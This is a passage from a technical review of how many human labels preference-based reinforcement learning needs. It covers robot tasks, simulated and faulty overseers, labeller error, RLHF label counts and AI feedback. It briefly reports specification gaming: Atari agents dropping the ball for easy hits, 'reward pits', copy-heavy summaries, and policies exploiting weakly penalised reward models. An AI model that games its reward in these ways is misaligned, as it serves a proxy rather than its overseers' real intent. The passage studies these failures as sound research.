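A backflip took 900 answers in 2017 and 50 with PEBBLE in 2021, but the two experiments differed too much to conclude that PEBBLE is 18 times as efficient. The hoppers had different bodies and came from different collections of simulated tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. In both cases the researchers taught the robot and judged the result themselves. The 2017 hopper had to land upright and repeat the trick, while Lee and colleagues published videos without stating a criterion or success rate. The 1,032 labels that Kompatscher and colleagues used were for a double backflip. In a fair comparison, the same people would teach the same robot several times with each method and judge success by the same standard.

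The feedback budgets below have the same limitation. The most reliable estimates of how much feedback a method saves come from studies that ran two methods on the same task with the same overseer, such as the comparison of SURF and PEBBLE on opening a window.

| Method | Task | Queries | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Three walking and running robots | 400–1,400 | Simulated |
| PEBBLE | Six robot-arm tasks | 2,500–50,000 | Simulated |
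| PEBBLE | Backflip, pole swing | 50 each | The researchers |
| PEBBLE | Leg wave, walking on two legs | 200 each | The researchers |
| SURF | Opening a window | 400 | Simulated |
| SURF | Two-legged walker, seen as images | 200 | Simulated |
| Few-shot preference learning | Six robot-arm tasks | 200–2,500, after 1.5 million on earlier tasks | Simulated |
| Few-shot preference learning | Two-jointed arm | 48 | Four people |
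| Few-shot preference learning | Closing a window, closing a door | 64 and 100 | One person |
| Reward-free representations | 16 movement and navigation tasks | 2,000 | Simulated |
| Reward-free representations | Pressing a button, turning a pen | 200 and 100 | People, in existing datasets |
| ROVED | Eight robot-arm tasks | 50–80% fewer than PEBBLE | Simulated |
| ROVED, after a related task | Opening a drawer or window | As few as 2,500 | Simulated |

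## Human mistakes and simulated overseers

Most published query counts come from simulated overseers, which answer instantly from a known reward and usually make no mistakes. People answer too slowly for the number of runs a fair comparison needs. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on four tasks with six kinds of overseer, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 training runs. Even with 1,000 queries per run, a person taking 3.6 seconds per answer would need 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. Each additional method would take another six weeks.

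A known reward also lets researchers grade the agent afterwards. But simulating an overseer from that reward leaves out wrong key presses, fatigue and people's own opinions of how a robot should walk.

### Simulated overseers with faults

Lee and colleagues therefore built some human failings into the program. It first scores each clip by a weighted sum of the true rewards *r*ₜ of its *H* steps:

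*S* = Σ *γ*^(*H* − *t*) *r*ₜ.

With *γ* = 1, every step counts equally. With a smaller *γ*, the end of the clip counts for more. The program then prefers clip 1 with probability

*P*(1) = exp(*βS*₁) / (exp(*βS*₁) + exp(*βS*₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number, *β*, for how reliably the overseer picks the better clip. At *β* = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as *β* grows the overseer approaches perfection. Before choosing, the program can also skip the pair or declare a tie, and after choosing it can flip its answer. One of the six overseers was perfect, and each of the others had a single fault:

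| Fault | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Flips 10% of its answers |
| Probabilistic choice | Chooses by the formula with *β* = 1, so it errs most often on close pairs |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both clips earn less than a tenth of the policy's current average per clip |
| Ties | Declares a tie if the clips differ by less than a tenth of that average |
| Short sight | Uses *γ* = 0.9 |

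The short-sighted overseer gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about two thirds of the total weight and the first ten almost none.

Wrong labels did the most damage. Both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often performed poorly when the overseer flipped answers or chose probabilistically. But on the four-legged robot, the overseer that declared ties and the one that skipped poor pairs both produced better agents than the one that always named the true winner. A perfect overseer has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so the reward model learns to separate clips that deserve nearly the same reward.

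Real people may use the tie button differently from a simulated overseer, which declares a tie only when the rewards are close. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of expert judgements of aesthetics, annotators called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking. They probably declared some ties where other annotators could see a difference. The benefit in *B-Pref* is therefore the most we could expect from a tie button.

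### What a wrong label costs

Information theory gives a rough price for mistakes. If the reward model gives both answers even odds and a share *e* of answers is wrong at random, each answer carries at most

1 − *H*(*e*) bits,

where *H* is now the entropy formula used earlier for choosing questions. The last column of the table assumes 3.6 seconds per answer.

| Wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Answers needed to match 100 perfect ones | Time to match 5,500 perfect ones |
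|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 | 5.5 hours |
| 5% | 0.71 | 140 | 7.7 hours |
| 10% | 0.53 | 188 | 10.4 hours |
| 20% | 0.28 | 360 | 19.8 hours |
| 30% | 0.12 | 842 | 46 hours |

An error rate of 5% thus requires about 1.4 times as many answers, and 10% requires about 1.9 times as many. The number needed rises steeply at higher error rates, and at 50% no number of answers is enough.

This idealised calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, and that the learner knows the error rate and extracts all the information from each label. People make more mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm, so the learner may need fewer labels than calculated. It may also need more, because wrong labels change the policy and therefore the clips that people see next. Mistakes also add proportionally more labels when the answer is predictable. If the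 model already gives one answer a probability of 0.88, the learner needs about 1.5 times as many labels at a 5% error rate as it would with no errors.

Asking several people the same question is a poor way to recover the lost information. If 10% of answers are wrong, three answers about one pair provide at most 0.86 bits in total, while three answers about three unrelated pairs provide up to 1.59 bits. Repeated questions are still useful for measuring how often people err.

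The reward model can also allow for mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tried a similar correction with a simulated overseer that made errors 10% of the time, and found only marginal gains. But they softened the label, from 1 to 0.95, whereas Christiano and colleagues softened the model's prediction. When the overseer gets an obvious pair wrong, softening the prediction nearly eliminates the wrong answer's effect on the reward model, while softening the label reduces it by only about 5%. The weak result in *B-Pref* is therefore not evidence against the original correction.

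### Real mistakes in Atari

The contractors who labelled Atari clips for Ibarz and colleagues gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. To test how much this mattered, the researchers added random mistakes to simulated labels at various rates. At the contractors' error rate, the mistakes had little effect on performance in most games but seriously harmed it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Most games probably had more labels than they needed. Pong, for example, needed very few of the 6,800 simulated labels available. Montezuma's Revenge had no surplus because its rewards are so rare. Suppose that only 5% of the 6,800 pairs contain a reward, so that only 340 labels are informative. If the annotator mistakenly names a winner in 5% of the other pairs, that adds 323 false preferences, almost as many as the true ones.

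Human labels also did clearly worse than simulated ones in Pong and Breakout, and random mistakes can't explain why. Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors had taught the agent a different goal, because they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Under the reward model trained on their answers, the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors' dislike of deaths had made the agent passive.

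The annotators also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This well-meant preference should help in games that are hard to explore, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The same kind of encouragement had worked well in Enduro in 2017, when people rewarded progress towards overtaking. The difference may be that a car closing on another soon passes it, while an agent in Montezuma's Revenge can keep heading for a promising spot without ever gaining anything.

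### When people and programs disagree

A person who contradicts the known reward has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared their own answers with those of a simulated overseer on maze, locomotion and robot-arm tasks, and found high rates of disagreement on all three. In one maze example, the human considered which way the robot was heading, but the simulated overseer did not.

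They suspected that the usual reward model was partly to blame, because it adds up the rewards of separate moments and gives every moment equal weight. Their model instead reads the clip in order. The reward for each step can depend on everything that came before, and each step also gets a weight *w*ₜ, so that the clip's score becomes

Σ *w*ₜ *r*ₜ.

The weights rose sharply at decisive moments, such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over.

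All the agents below learned from recordings. Those in the middle two columns used the same human labels, between 100 and 1,000 per task.

| Tasks | Usual reward model | Weighted model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 20 | 49 | 59 |
| Four sets of hopper and walker recordings | 62 | 84 | 84 |
| Four sets of robot-arm recordings | 73 | 75 | 79 |

On the hopper and walker, the better model closed nearly the whole gap with no extra answers. Some apparent human error therefore comes from a reward model that misrepresents how people judge a clip. The researchers labelled the clips themselves and knew the tasks well, so the results provide little evidence of how well the model works with careless answers.

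*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives another example of people disagreeing with the true reward. Five volunteers compared clips that had their true total rewards displayed above them, which the volunteers could use when they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route. They might have disagreed with the true reward more often if they hadn't seen the numbers.

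A method can do better with human labels than with simulated ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), the *Preference Transformer* reward model did much worse on simulated labels than on human ones when combined with one offline learning algorithm, but about equally well on both when combined with another. A method's score with a simulated overseer therefore doesn't reliably predict even whether it would do better or worse with people.

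### Consistency and fatigue

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were much less stable than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

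If each person had a fixed preference and missed it at random with probability *e*, the two answers would match with probability

(1 − *e*)² + *e*².

This equals 0.68 when *e* is 0.2. At that error rate, 3.6 times as many answers are needed under the ideal calculation. The estimate is rough because the participants could also answer "about the same" and some may have changed their minds. Choosing between two chatbot answers is also harder than seeing which robot runs faster.

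This inconsistency is widespread among annotators, not limited to a few careless ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two collections of human scores for chatbot answers for cases where one person had rated similar prompts at least 15 points apart. The median annotator did this on more than half of the similar pairs in one collection and about a third in the other. These rates overstate the number of mistakes, since similar prompts can deserve different scores, but screening out the worst annotators would still leave most of the inconsistency in place.

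There is much less evidence on fatigue, although a person who labels clips for five hours surely tires. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning questions based on each annotator's mood and tiredness, but tests this on simulated annotators whose fatigue rises after a set number of labels. Existing datasets can't supply the missing evidence because they rarely record how long an annotator had been working or when they last took a break (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

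A project could collect this evidence by repeating 20 pairs at the start and end of a session, which would add 40 answers and take less than two and a half minutes. Twenty pairs give only a coarse estimate, with a standard error of about nine percentage points if the true agreement is 80%, but combining several sessions would soon reveal a decline.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

More labels average out a slip of the finger, but not an error that most people make in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this to strain. Their hypothesis, which they have not yet tested, is that stressful working conditions change what annotators reward. Suppose rested people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time and strained people only 40% of the time. If strained people give 70% of the labels, A wins

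0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

of the comparisons. The reward model will rank B higher, and a million more labels collected under the same conditions would only make that ranking more certain. This happens even if the annotators never influence one another.

Failing to notice something has the same effect. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that people always recognise as worth 1, and an action B that is worth 10 but looks worthless 60% of the time. People choose A in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to rate A above B. Extra labels can't fix this, but a longer clip, a better camera angle or a more expert overseer might.

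A project should therefore budget differently for random mistakes and shared biases. It can pay for more answers to offset random mistakes, but correcting a shared bias requires changing the instructions, the working conditions or what people see. The project may not discover the bias until someone watches the finished agent. In Pong, telling contractors to prioritize points over rallies might have helped more than collecting another thousand labels.

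### Overseers of unequal reliability

When several people share the labelling, the program can learn whom to rely on. Someone who is wrong every time is as informative as someone who is right every time, provided the program knows to reverse the answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method that gives each overseer *k* a trust value *α*ₖ. The predicted probability that this overseer prefers clip 1 is

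*P*ₖ(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ₖ(*R*₁ − *R*₂))),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the clips' predicted total rewards. A positive trust value means that the overseer tends to choose the better clip, a value near zero that the answers are noise, and a negative value that they are backwards. The program learns the trust values together with the reward model. No two overseers need to judge the same pair, so the method spends nothing on repeated questions.

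Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves its predictions unchanged, so the program could learn the opposite of the task and treat its reliable overseers as backward. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with equal trust in everyone and all predicted rewards at zero, so that the first updates follow the majority. In simulations with ten overseers, this method chose the correct signs about 99% of the time whenever reliable overseers outnumbered backward ones. With one reliable overseer and three backward ones, it failed in all 200 runs.

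They then trained robots with four overseers, one of whom gave reversed labels. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels one at a time, succeeded about half as often. PEBBLE, which gives every overseer's labels equal weight, stayed near zero.

A test with five overseers on the two-legged walker compared random answers with reversed ones. With two reliable overseers and three who answered at random, the walker scored 263 after 500 queries. Replacing one random overseer with a backward one raised the score to 533, because the program could use that overseer's answers. Both groups reached high scores with 3,000 queries or more, as the noise averaged out. Extra queries did not help in this way when backward overseers dominated.

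Simulated overseers gave all the answers in these tests, and they fell into reliable, random and backward types much more neatly than people do. The method also judges each overseer by how much they agree with the others, so if every contractor prefers hitting the ball to scoring, they will all earn high trust. It could also reverse the answers of a lone annotator with a legitimate but unusual view, a danger that Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge.

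*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how people want robots to behave in social situations, handles disagreement more gently. All participants answer the same 20 scenarios, which measure how consistent each person is. The study gives inconsistent participants less weight when combining answers across people, but it doesn't adjust the predictions for each individual, so those can still reflect unusual preferences.

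### Tasks beyond any one expert

Sometimes nobody available can judge the result. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking a language model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The information table is not useful in such cases, because it applies only when people know the right answer and occasionally fail to give it.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses feedback that narrow specialists can give even when they don't know the full answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but can say with confidence that the problem is not the heart. Each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who is responsible for one of the *K* options and says only whether that option is correct. The response either identifies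 the correct answer or rules out one option.

Answers of "no" are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Because the specialist is chosen at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. A wrong answer from the system therefore matches it in one case out of *K* − 1 on average, so

error rate = (*K* − 1) × share of questions where the system chose the ruled-out option.

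If each label rules out one wrong option out of four, a system that picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time has an error rate of about 15%. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 such labels gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for a small language model, the same as the full set of correct answers gave. The estimate varied almost twice as much between samples as one based on 300 correct answers.

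To match the precision of ordinary labels, the number of "no" labels has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*,

where *A* is the system's accuracy. With four options and 80% accuracy, the factor is 3.5. It grows quickly on harder problems. Yin and colleagues also had a language model assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, which it did correctly only about 20% of the time. There the factor is 71, so ruling out an option would have to be very much quicker than finding the right answer to save any expert time.

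The same labels can help improve systems as well as measure them. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidate designs in an automated search for better ways of combining language-model agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. However, they derived all the "no" labels from known answers, so no specialist ruled out the correct option by mistake. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which tasks like writing a summary or teaching a robot to walk don't have.

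## Human comparisons in training language models

Language models learn from human comparisons in much the same way as Atari agents. A prompt, such as a question or an article to summarise, replaces the situation, and two responses replace the two clips. A reward model again learns from people's choices and guides the training of the policy, which here is the language model. Its actions are tokens, the words and parts of words it writes one after another.

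In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built the reward model from a copy of the language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The copy had already learned to process language from a huge collection of web pages, so it only had to learn from the human answers which texts people prefer.

They also penalised the policy for drifting away from the original language model. The total reward for a response is

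*R* = *r* − *β* ln(*π*/*ρ*),

where *r* is the reward model's score, and *π* and *ρ* are the probabilities that the current model and the original one would write that response. With *β* = 0.05, a response that training has made a million times as likely loses 0.69. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model has learned to judge.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied the strength of this penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Weakening it improved the summaries at first, but weakening it further made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Frozen reward models had failed in a similar way in Atari games.

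### Reading takes longer than watching

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would average 111 seconds per comparison, about 30 times as long as contractors needed for a pair of Atari clips. Part of that time went to checking quality. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they took each one to mean without having seen the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

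Labellers spend much of their effort understanding the prompt, so researchers often ask for more than one judgement per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four responses, which yields up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 labelled pairs but contains at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others, so counting pairs can greatly overstate how informative a dataset is. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together.

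A better display can make comparisons more accurate but slower. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) split each response into short claims, faded the less relevant ones and linked similar claims across the two responses. In a study with 160 participants, this raised agreement with existing human labels by 4.7%, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer.

If accuracy rises from 70% to 74.7%, each answer carries about 55% more information, by the formula used earlier for random mistakes. The extra 18 seconds are then worthwhile if an ordinary comparison takes longer than 33 seconds. Shi and colleagues add that the display suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone, style or coherence.

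### Label counts from 2019 to 2023

The number of labels grew quickly as the tasks became broader.

| Source | Task | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing a story in a given style | 5,000 choices among four |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summarising posts or news articles | 60,000 choices among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarising posts | 64,832 pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | About 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses to rank |

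In 2023, Meta reported 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023).

#### Style and summaries

For the style tasks, people picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a book. When the model was trained on 5,000 of these answers, people preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 10,000 or 20,000 answers made little difference. In a separate test with a simulated overseer, Ziegler and colleagues needed 20,000 to 60,000 queries to come close to the results of training directly on the known reward, which is a stricter standard than beating the original model.

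A model trained on many human labels can still learn the wrong behaviour. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarisation, a model trained on 60,000 answers from labellers mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers judged summaries by checking for copying because it was quick.

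Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labellers. They trained the labellers on shared examples, discussed difficult cases with them in a chat room, and kept measuring how often labellers and researchers agreed. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from written examples.

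They also found that doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, raising it another five points would take 23 times as many labels, or about 1.5 million. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by 1.8 points, as much as tripling the labels would, and took no human time.

Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. Taking the majority of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually asked only one person about each pair so that they could cover more pairs. Discarding uncertain answers, or all the answers from less reliable labellers, did not improve the reward model.

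Some sources give larger totals for this dataset because the full release includes later batches and evaluation data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 92,842 training comparisons and 84,625 validation comparisons in that release.

#### Instructions and chat

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models to handle almost any written request. About 40 contractors wrote example responses to some 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model scored the responses. Labellers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

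Reward models also predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group almost as well as those of labellers within it, at 69.6% accuracy compared with 72.4%. All the labellers had passed the same screening, however, so this is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and said how much better their choice was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used the strength of the preference in training. If *R*₁ is the score of the chosen response and *R*₂ that of the other, the predicted probability of the choice becomes

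*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂ − *m*))),

where *m* is larger for stronger preferences. With *m* = 1, a lead of one point gives a probability of only 0.5, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. This supplies some of the information that an ordinary comparison leaves out, and the annotator has already done the reading.

On tests of helpfulness, the reward model predicted the human choice 80.7% of the time when annotators rated one response significantly better, but 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when they rated the difference negligible. Its accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped collecting labels.

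The annotators worked in weekly batches so that the reward model kept up with the changing chat model. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended batches after trying to collect answers continuously. Continuous collection gave better summaries, but it complicated the software, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had often trained on that person's answers.

Reading the responses in Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take roughly 33,000 hours, or 16 working years, at 250 words a minute. Responses average 234 tokens, so each pair contains about 350 words and takes 84 seconds to read. This estimate excludes the time to write prompts or read earlier turns of the conversation.

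#### What developers have disclosed since

These counts describe older models and are a poor guide to what developers collect now. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, takes its account of Anthropic's comparisons from a 2022 paper. Anthropic's crowdworkers also rated how strong their preferences were, but the company used the ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Anthropic first trained its reward models on votes that people had already cast for other reasons on StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

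In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, but they did not give the number of labels. They used the model as a simulated overseer to find out how much asking better questions could reduce the number of labels needed.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model on prompts that ranged from creative writing to mathematics and code. The model wrote two responses to each prompt. A simulated overseer scored both and picked one at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes chose the lower-scored response.

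They compared four ways of collecting the choices:

- Offline training collects all the choices on responses from the original model. It then fits the reward model and trains the policy.
- Periodic training collects 25,600 choices at a time. After each round it trains a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 choices, without starting again.
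- Information-directed exploration works like online training but also selects which two responses to compare.

The online methods also learn from pairs of responses that no one has judged. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the overseer compares only two of them. The reward model then scores all 16, and the policy learns from the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as well as from the overseer's comparison.

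#### Keeping online training from collapsing

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply. Stopping before the decline, or training more slowly to delay it, gave worse results than the remedy Asghari and colleagues found.

In their method, the reward model estimates the probability *P* that one response would beat the other. The policy then makes the first response more or less likely in proportion to

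*P* − ½ + *ε*,

and does the same for the second response with its own probability, 1 − *P*. The small positive number *ε* is what they call an affirmative nudge. If *P* is 0.6 and there is no nudge, the two responses receive +0.1 and −0.1, which cancel out. With a nudge of 0.02, they receive +0.12 and −0.08, so on balance training slightly encourages what the model writes. This small change prevented the collapse without slower training.

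#### Modelling uncertainty about the reward

Asghari and colleagues attached 100 pairs of small networks to a single nine-billion-parameter reward model, instead of training many copies of the model to see where they disagree. In each pair, one network keeps its random starting weights and the other learns from the choices. The sum of their outputs is one estimate of the reward. The additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

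The fixed random networks make the 100 estimates differ at first, and the trainable networks bring them together only where there are choices to learn from. This makes misleading agreement less likely on unfamiliar kinds of response.

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. The program computes 100 predictions of the overseer's choice for each pair, then sends the overseer the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance. Christiano and colleagues used the same disagreement rule in 2017, but with a much worse estimate of uncertainty.

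The selected pairs can be easier to tell apart than the rejected ones, unlike the nearly identical robot clips that disagreement tends to select. When a prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." But in another example, about a 1933 order on gold, the most informative pair was two long explanations that reached the same conclusion. A person would need much more time to compare those than the two nearly identical sentences in the least informative pair.

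#### The tenfold gain and the projected thousandfold gain

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. If real people took 111 seconds per choice, that would reduce the work from about 6,200 hours to about 620.

The larger figure in the paper is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

*w*(*n*) = 1 − ½(*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

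to the share of comparisons that the trained model wins against the original after *n* choices, where *a* and *b* are constants. They then extended the curves. At one million choices, the projection predicts that their method would match offline training with one billion, a gain of 1,000 times. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, each used for one choice, so a billion choices lies 5,000 times beyond it. A small error in either curve would change the result enormously.

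In the experiment that found the tenfold gain, the same reward model answered the queries and graded the results. The experiment therefore measured how quickly a policy can learn to score well with that model, not how much human time was saved. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly warned that when the same people label a model's training data and grade the model, their grades don't show whether their judgements capture what the researchers wanted.

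People would also have to be available when each round starts. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 make 313 rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one ends. With 64 people on call, each answering one query per round, the answers would take about ten hours in total, plus the computing time between rounds. One person would need two hours per round. A developer might therefore prefer larger batches, even if they required more labels.

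#### Why some exploration rules waste comparisons

Theory suggests that the choice of pair matters as much as the decision to explore. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives the example of a model with three possible responses, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. An optimistic algorithm uses A as its baseline but has never sampled it. Its estimates of how B and C compare with A are therefore uncertain, so it favours both. When it draws two responses from its current policy, it compares B with C, which gives no information about A.

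Li and Yan proved that the algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of the reward divided by *β*. With a range of 1 and *β* = 0.02, a typical value for language models, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. To fix this, they compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The total loss over *T* comparisons then grows roughly as the square root of *T* when *β* is small. The proof covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts.

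Asghari and colleagues' rule avoids this particular mistake, because it measures uncertainty about the very choice that it sends to the overseer.

### AI feedback

A language model can also replace the person who labels the data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, developers give a capable model a description of the task, some written principles and perhaps a few examples, and ask it which of two responses is better. The rest of the training can stay the same.

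In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with human labels. The two sets agreed on 74.7% of pairs from Anthropic's dialogues and 78.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries. These rates are close to the 72% at which Stiennon's labellers agreed with each other.

Human and model labels aren't interchangeable even when their agreement rates are similar. A model tends to repeat a mistake across similar pairs, so its errors don't average out as careless human errors do. Xu and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels could correct them without human help. After five rounds of relabelling, its accuracy on the dialogues had risen from 75.0% to 75.7%.

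A reward model can also exaggerate a human tendency. When labellers shortened summaries while editing to improve them, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time. The largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues used in this test scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, because it had learned to favour length. Any policy trained on such a model's judgements will learn the same bias.

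Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained language models without judgements of their responses. The reward was the average log-probability that a second language model assigned to the words of a response. In comparisons judged by two larger AI models, the trained models, which had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, did better than their original versions.

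Gorbett and Shirazi say that their method "matches" a model trained on preference labels, but it won only 44% of the comparisons with that model, counting ties as half. Even a second model with random weights produced a policy that beat its starting point 55.8% of the time, so part of the gain came from something other than good judgement. The signal also rewards likely text whether or not it is true, and they acknowledge that long training could make the policy imitate the second model's style.

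### Sending only the hard cases to people

Xu and colleagues combined both kinds of label, in much the same way as ROVED does for robot clips. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the result. The program then calculates, for each pair,

Δ = score of the response labelled better − score of the other.

A large positive Δ means the reward model strongly supports the label, so the program keeps it. A strongly negative Δ means the label contradicts a clear pattern in the rest of the data, so the program reverses it. People label the pairs in between, starting with those closest to the reversed ones, where GPT-4o is most often wrong. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the machine labels that look most reliable.

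To save more time, Xu and colleagues ran this process on a random quarter of the data and let the final reward model label the rest. People labeled only 6% of all dialogue pairs and 7% of all summary pairs. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the dialogues and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. Each human label raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for the dialogues, and about five times as much for the summaries.

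They then trained a language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each trained model to the model before this training.

| Source of the labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
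| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels alone were almost as good as human ones for the summaries but useless for the dialogues, so a developer can't assume that a result on one task will hold on another. The mixed labels did better than human labels alone on both tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy labels, but they did not clean the all-human set in the same way. Doing so might have eliminated the difference.

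The labels in this test were also probably more consistent than those that Stiennon and colleagues described. If two people agree on 72% of pairs, a perfect model of their preferences can match at most 83% of individual labels, but the method reached 88% on the summaries. With less consistent labels, people might have to judge more than 7% of the pairs.

At 111 seconds per pair, labelling 6% of 100,000 pairs would take people 185 hours, compared with 3,083 hours for all of them. The actual saving in time may be smaller, because pairs that are hard for a model to label may also take people longer. Xu and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets, so they did not time people on the hard pairs.

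Even when a machine labels the pairs, people have to write the principles, check a small sample of the machine's most confident labels, and judge the finished model. The check matters because a misunderstanding in those labels would affect most of the data. Xu and colleagues used less than 0.1% of the pairs for it.

Experts can use their time more efficiently by improving the labeling instructions instead of correcting single labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several language models sort texts into categories using a written codebook, and experts use the models' disagreements to find definitions that need revising. A corrected definition guides every later case of the same kind instead of settling only one, and people can read and check it. The study concerns the annotation of large text collections, so the method's benefit for preference training is still untested.

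### Tasks that a program can check

Comparison labels are unnecessary where a program can check the answer, either by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution or by running tests on code. The reward then takes as little human effort as the score of an Atari game. Asghari and colleagues show a multiple-choice problem about walking speeds that the offline model got wrong and the information-directed model got right. Their overseer chose between whole responses, but an answer key would have been enough to mark the result.

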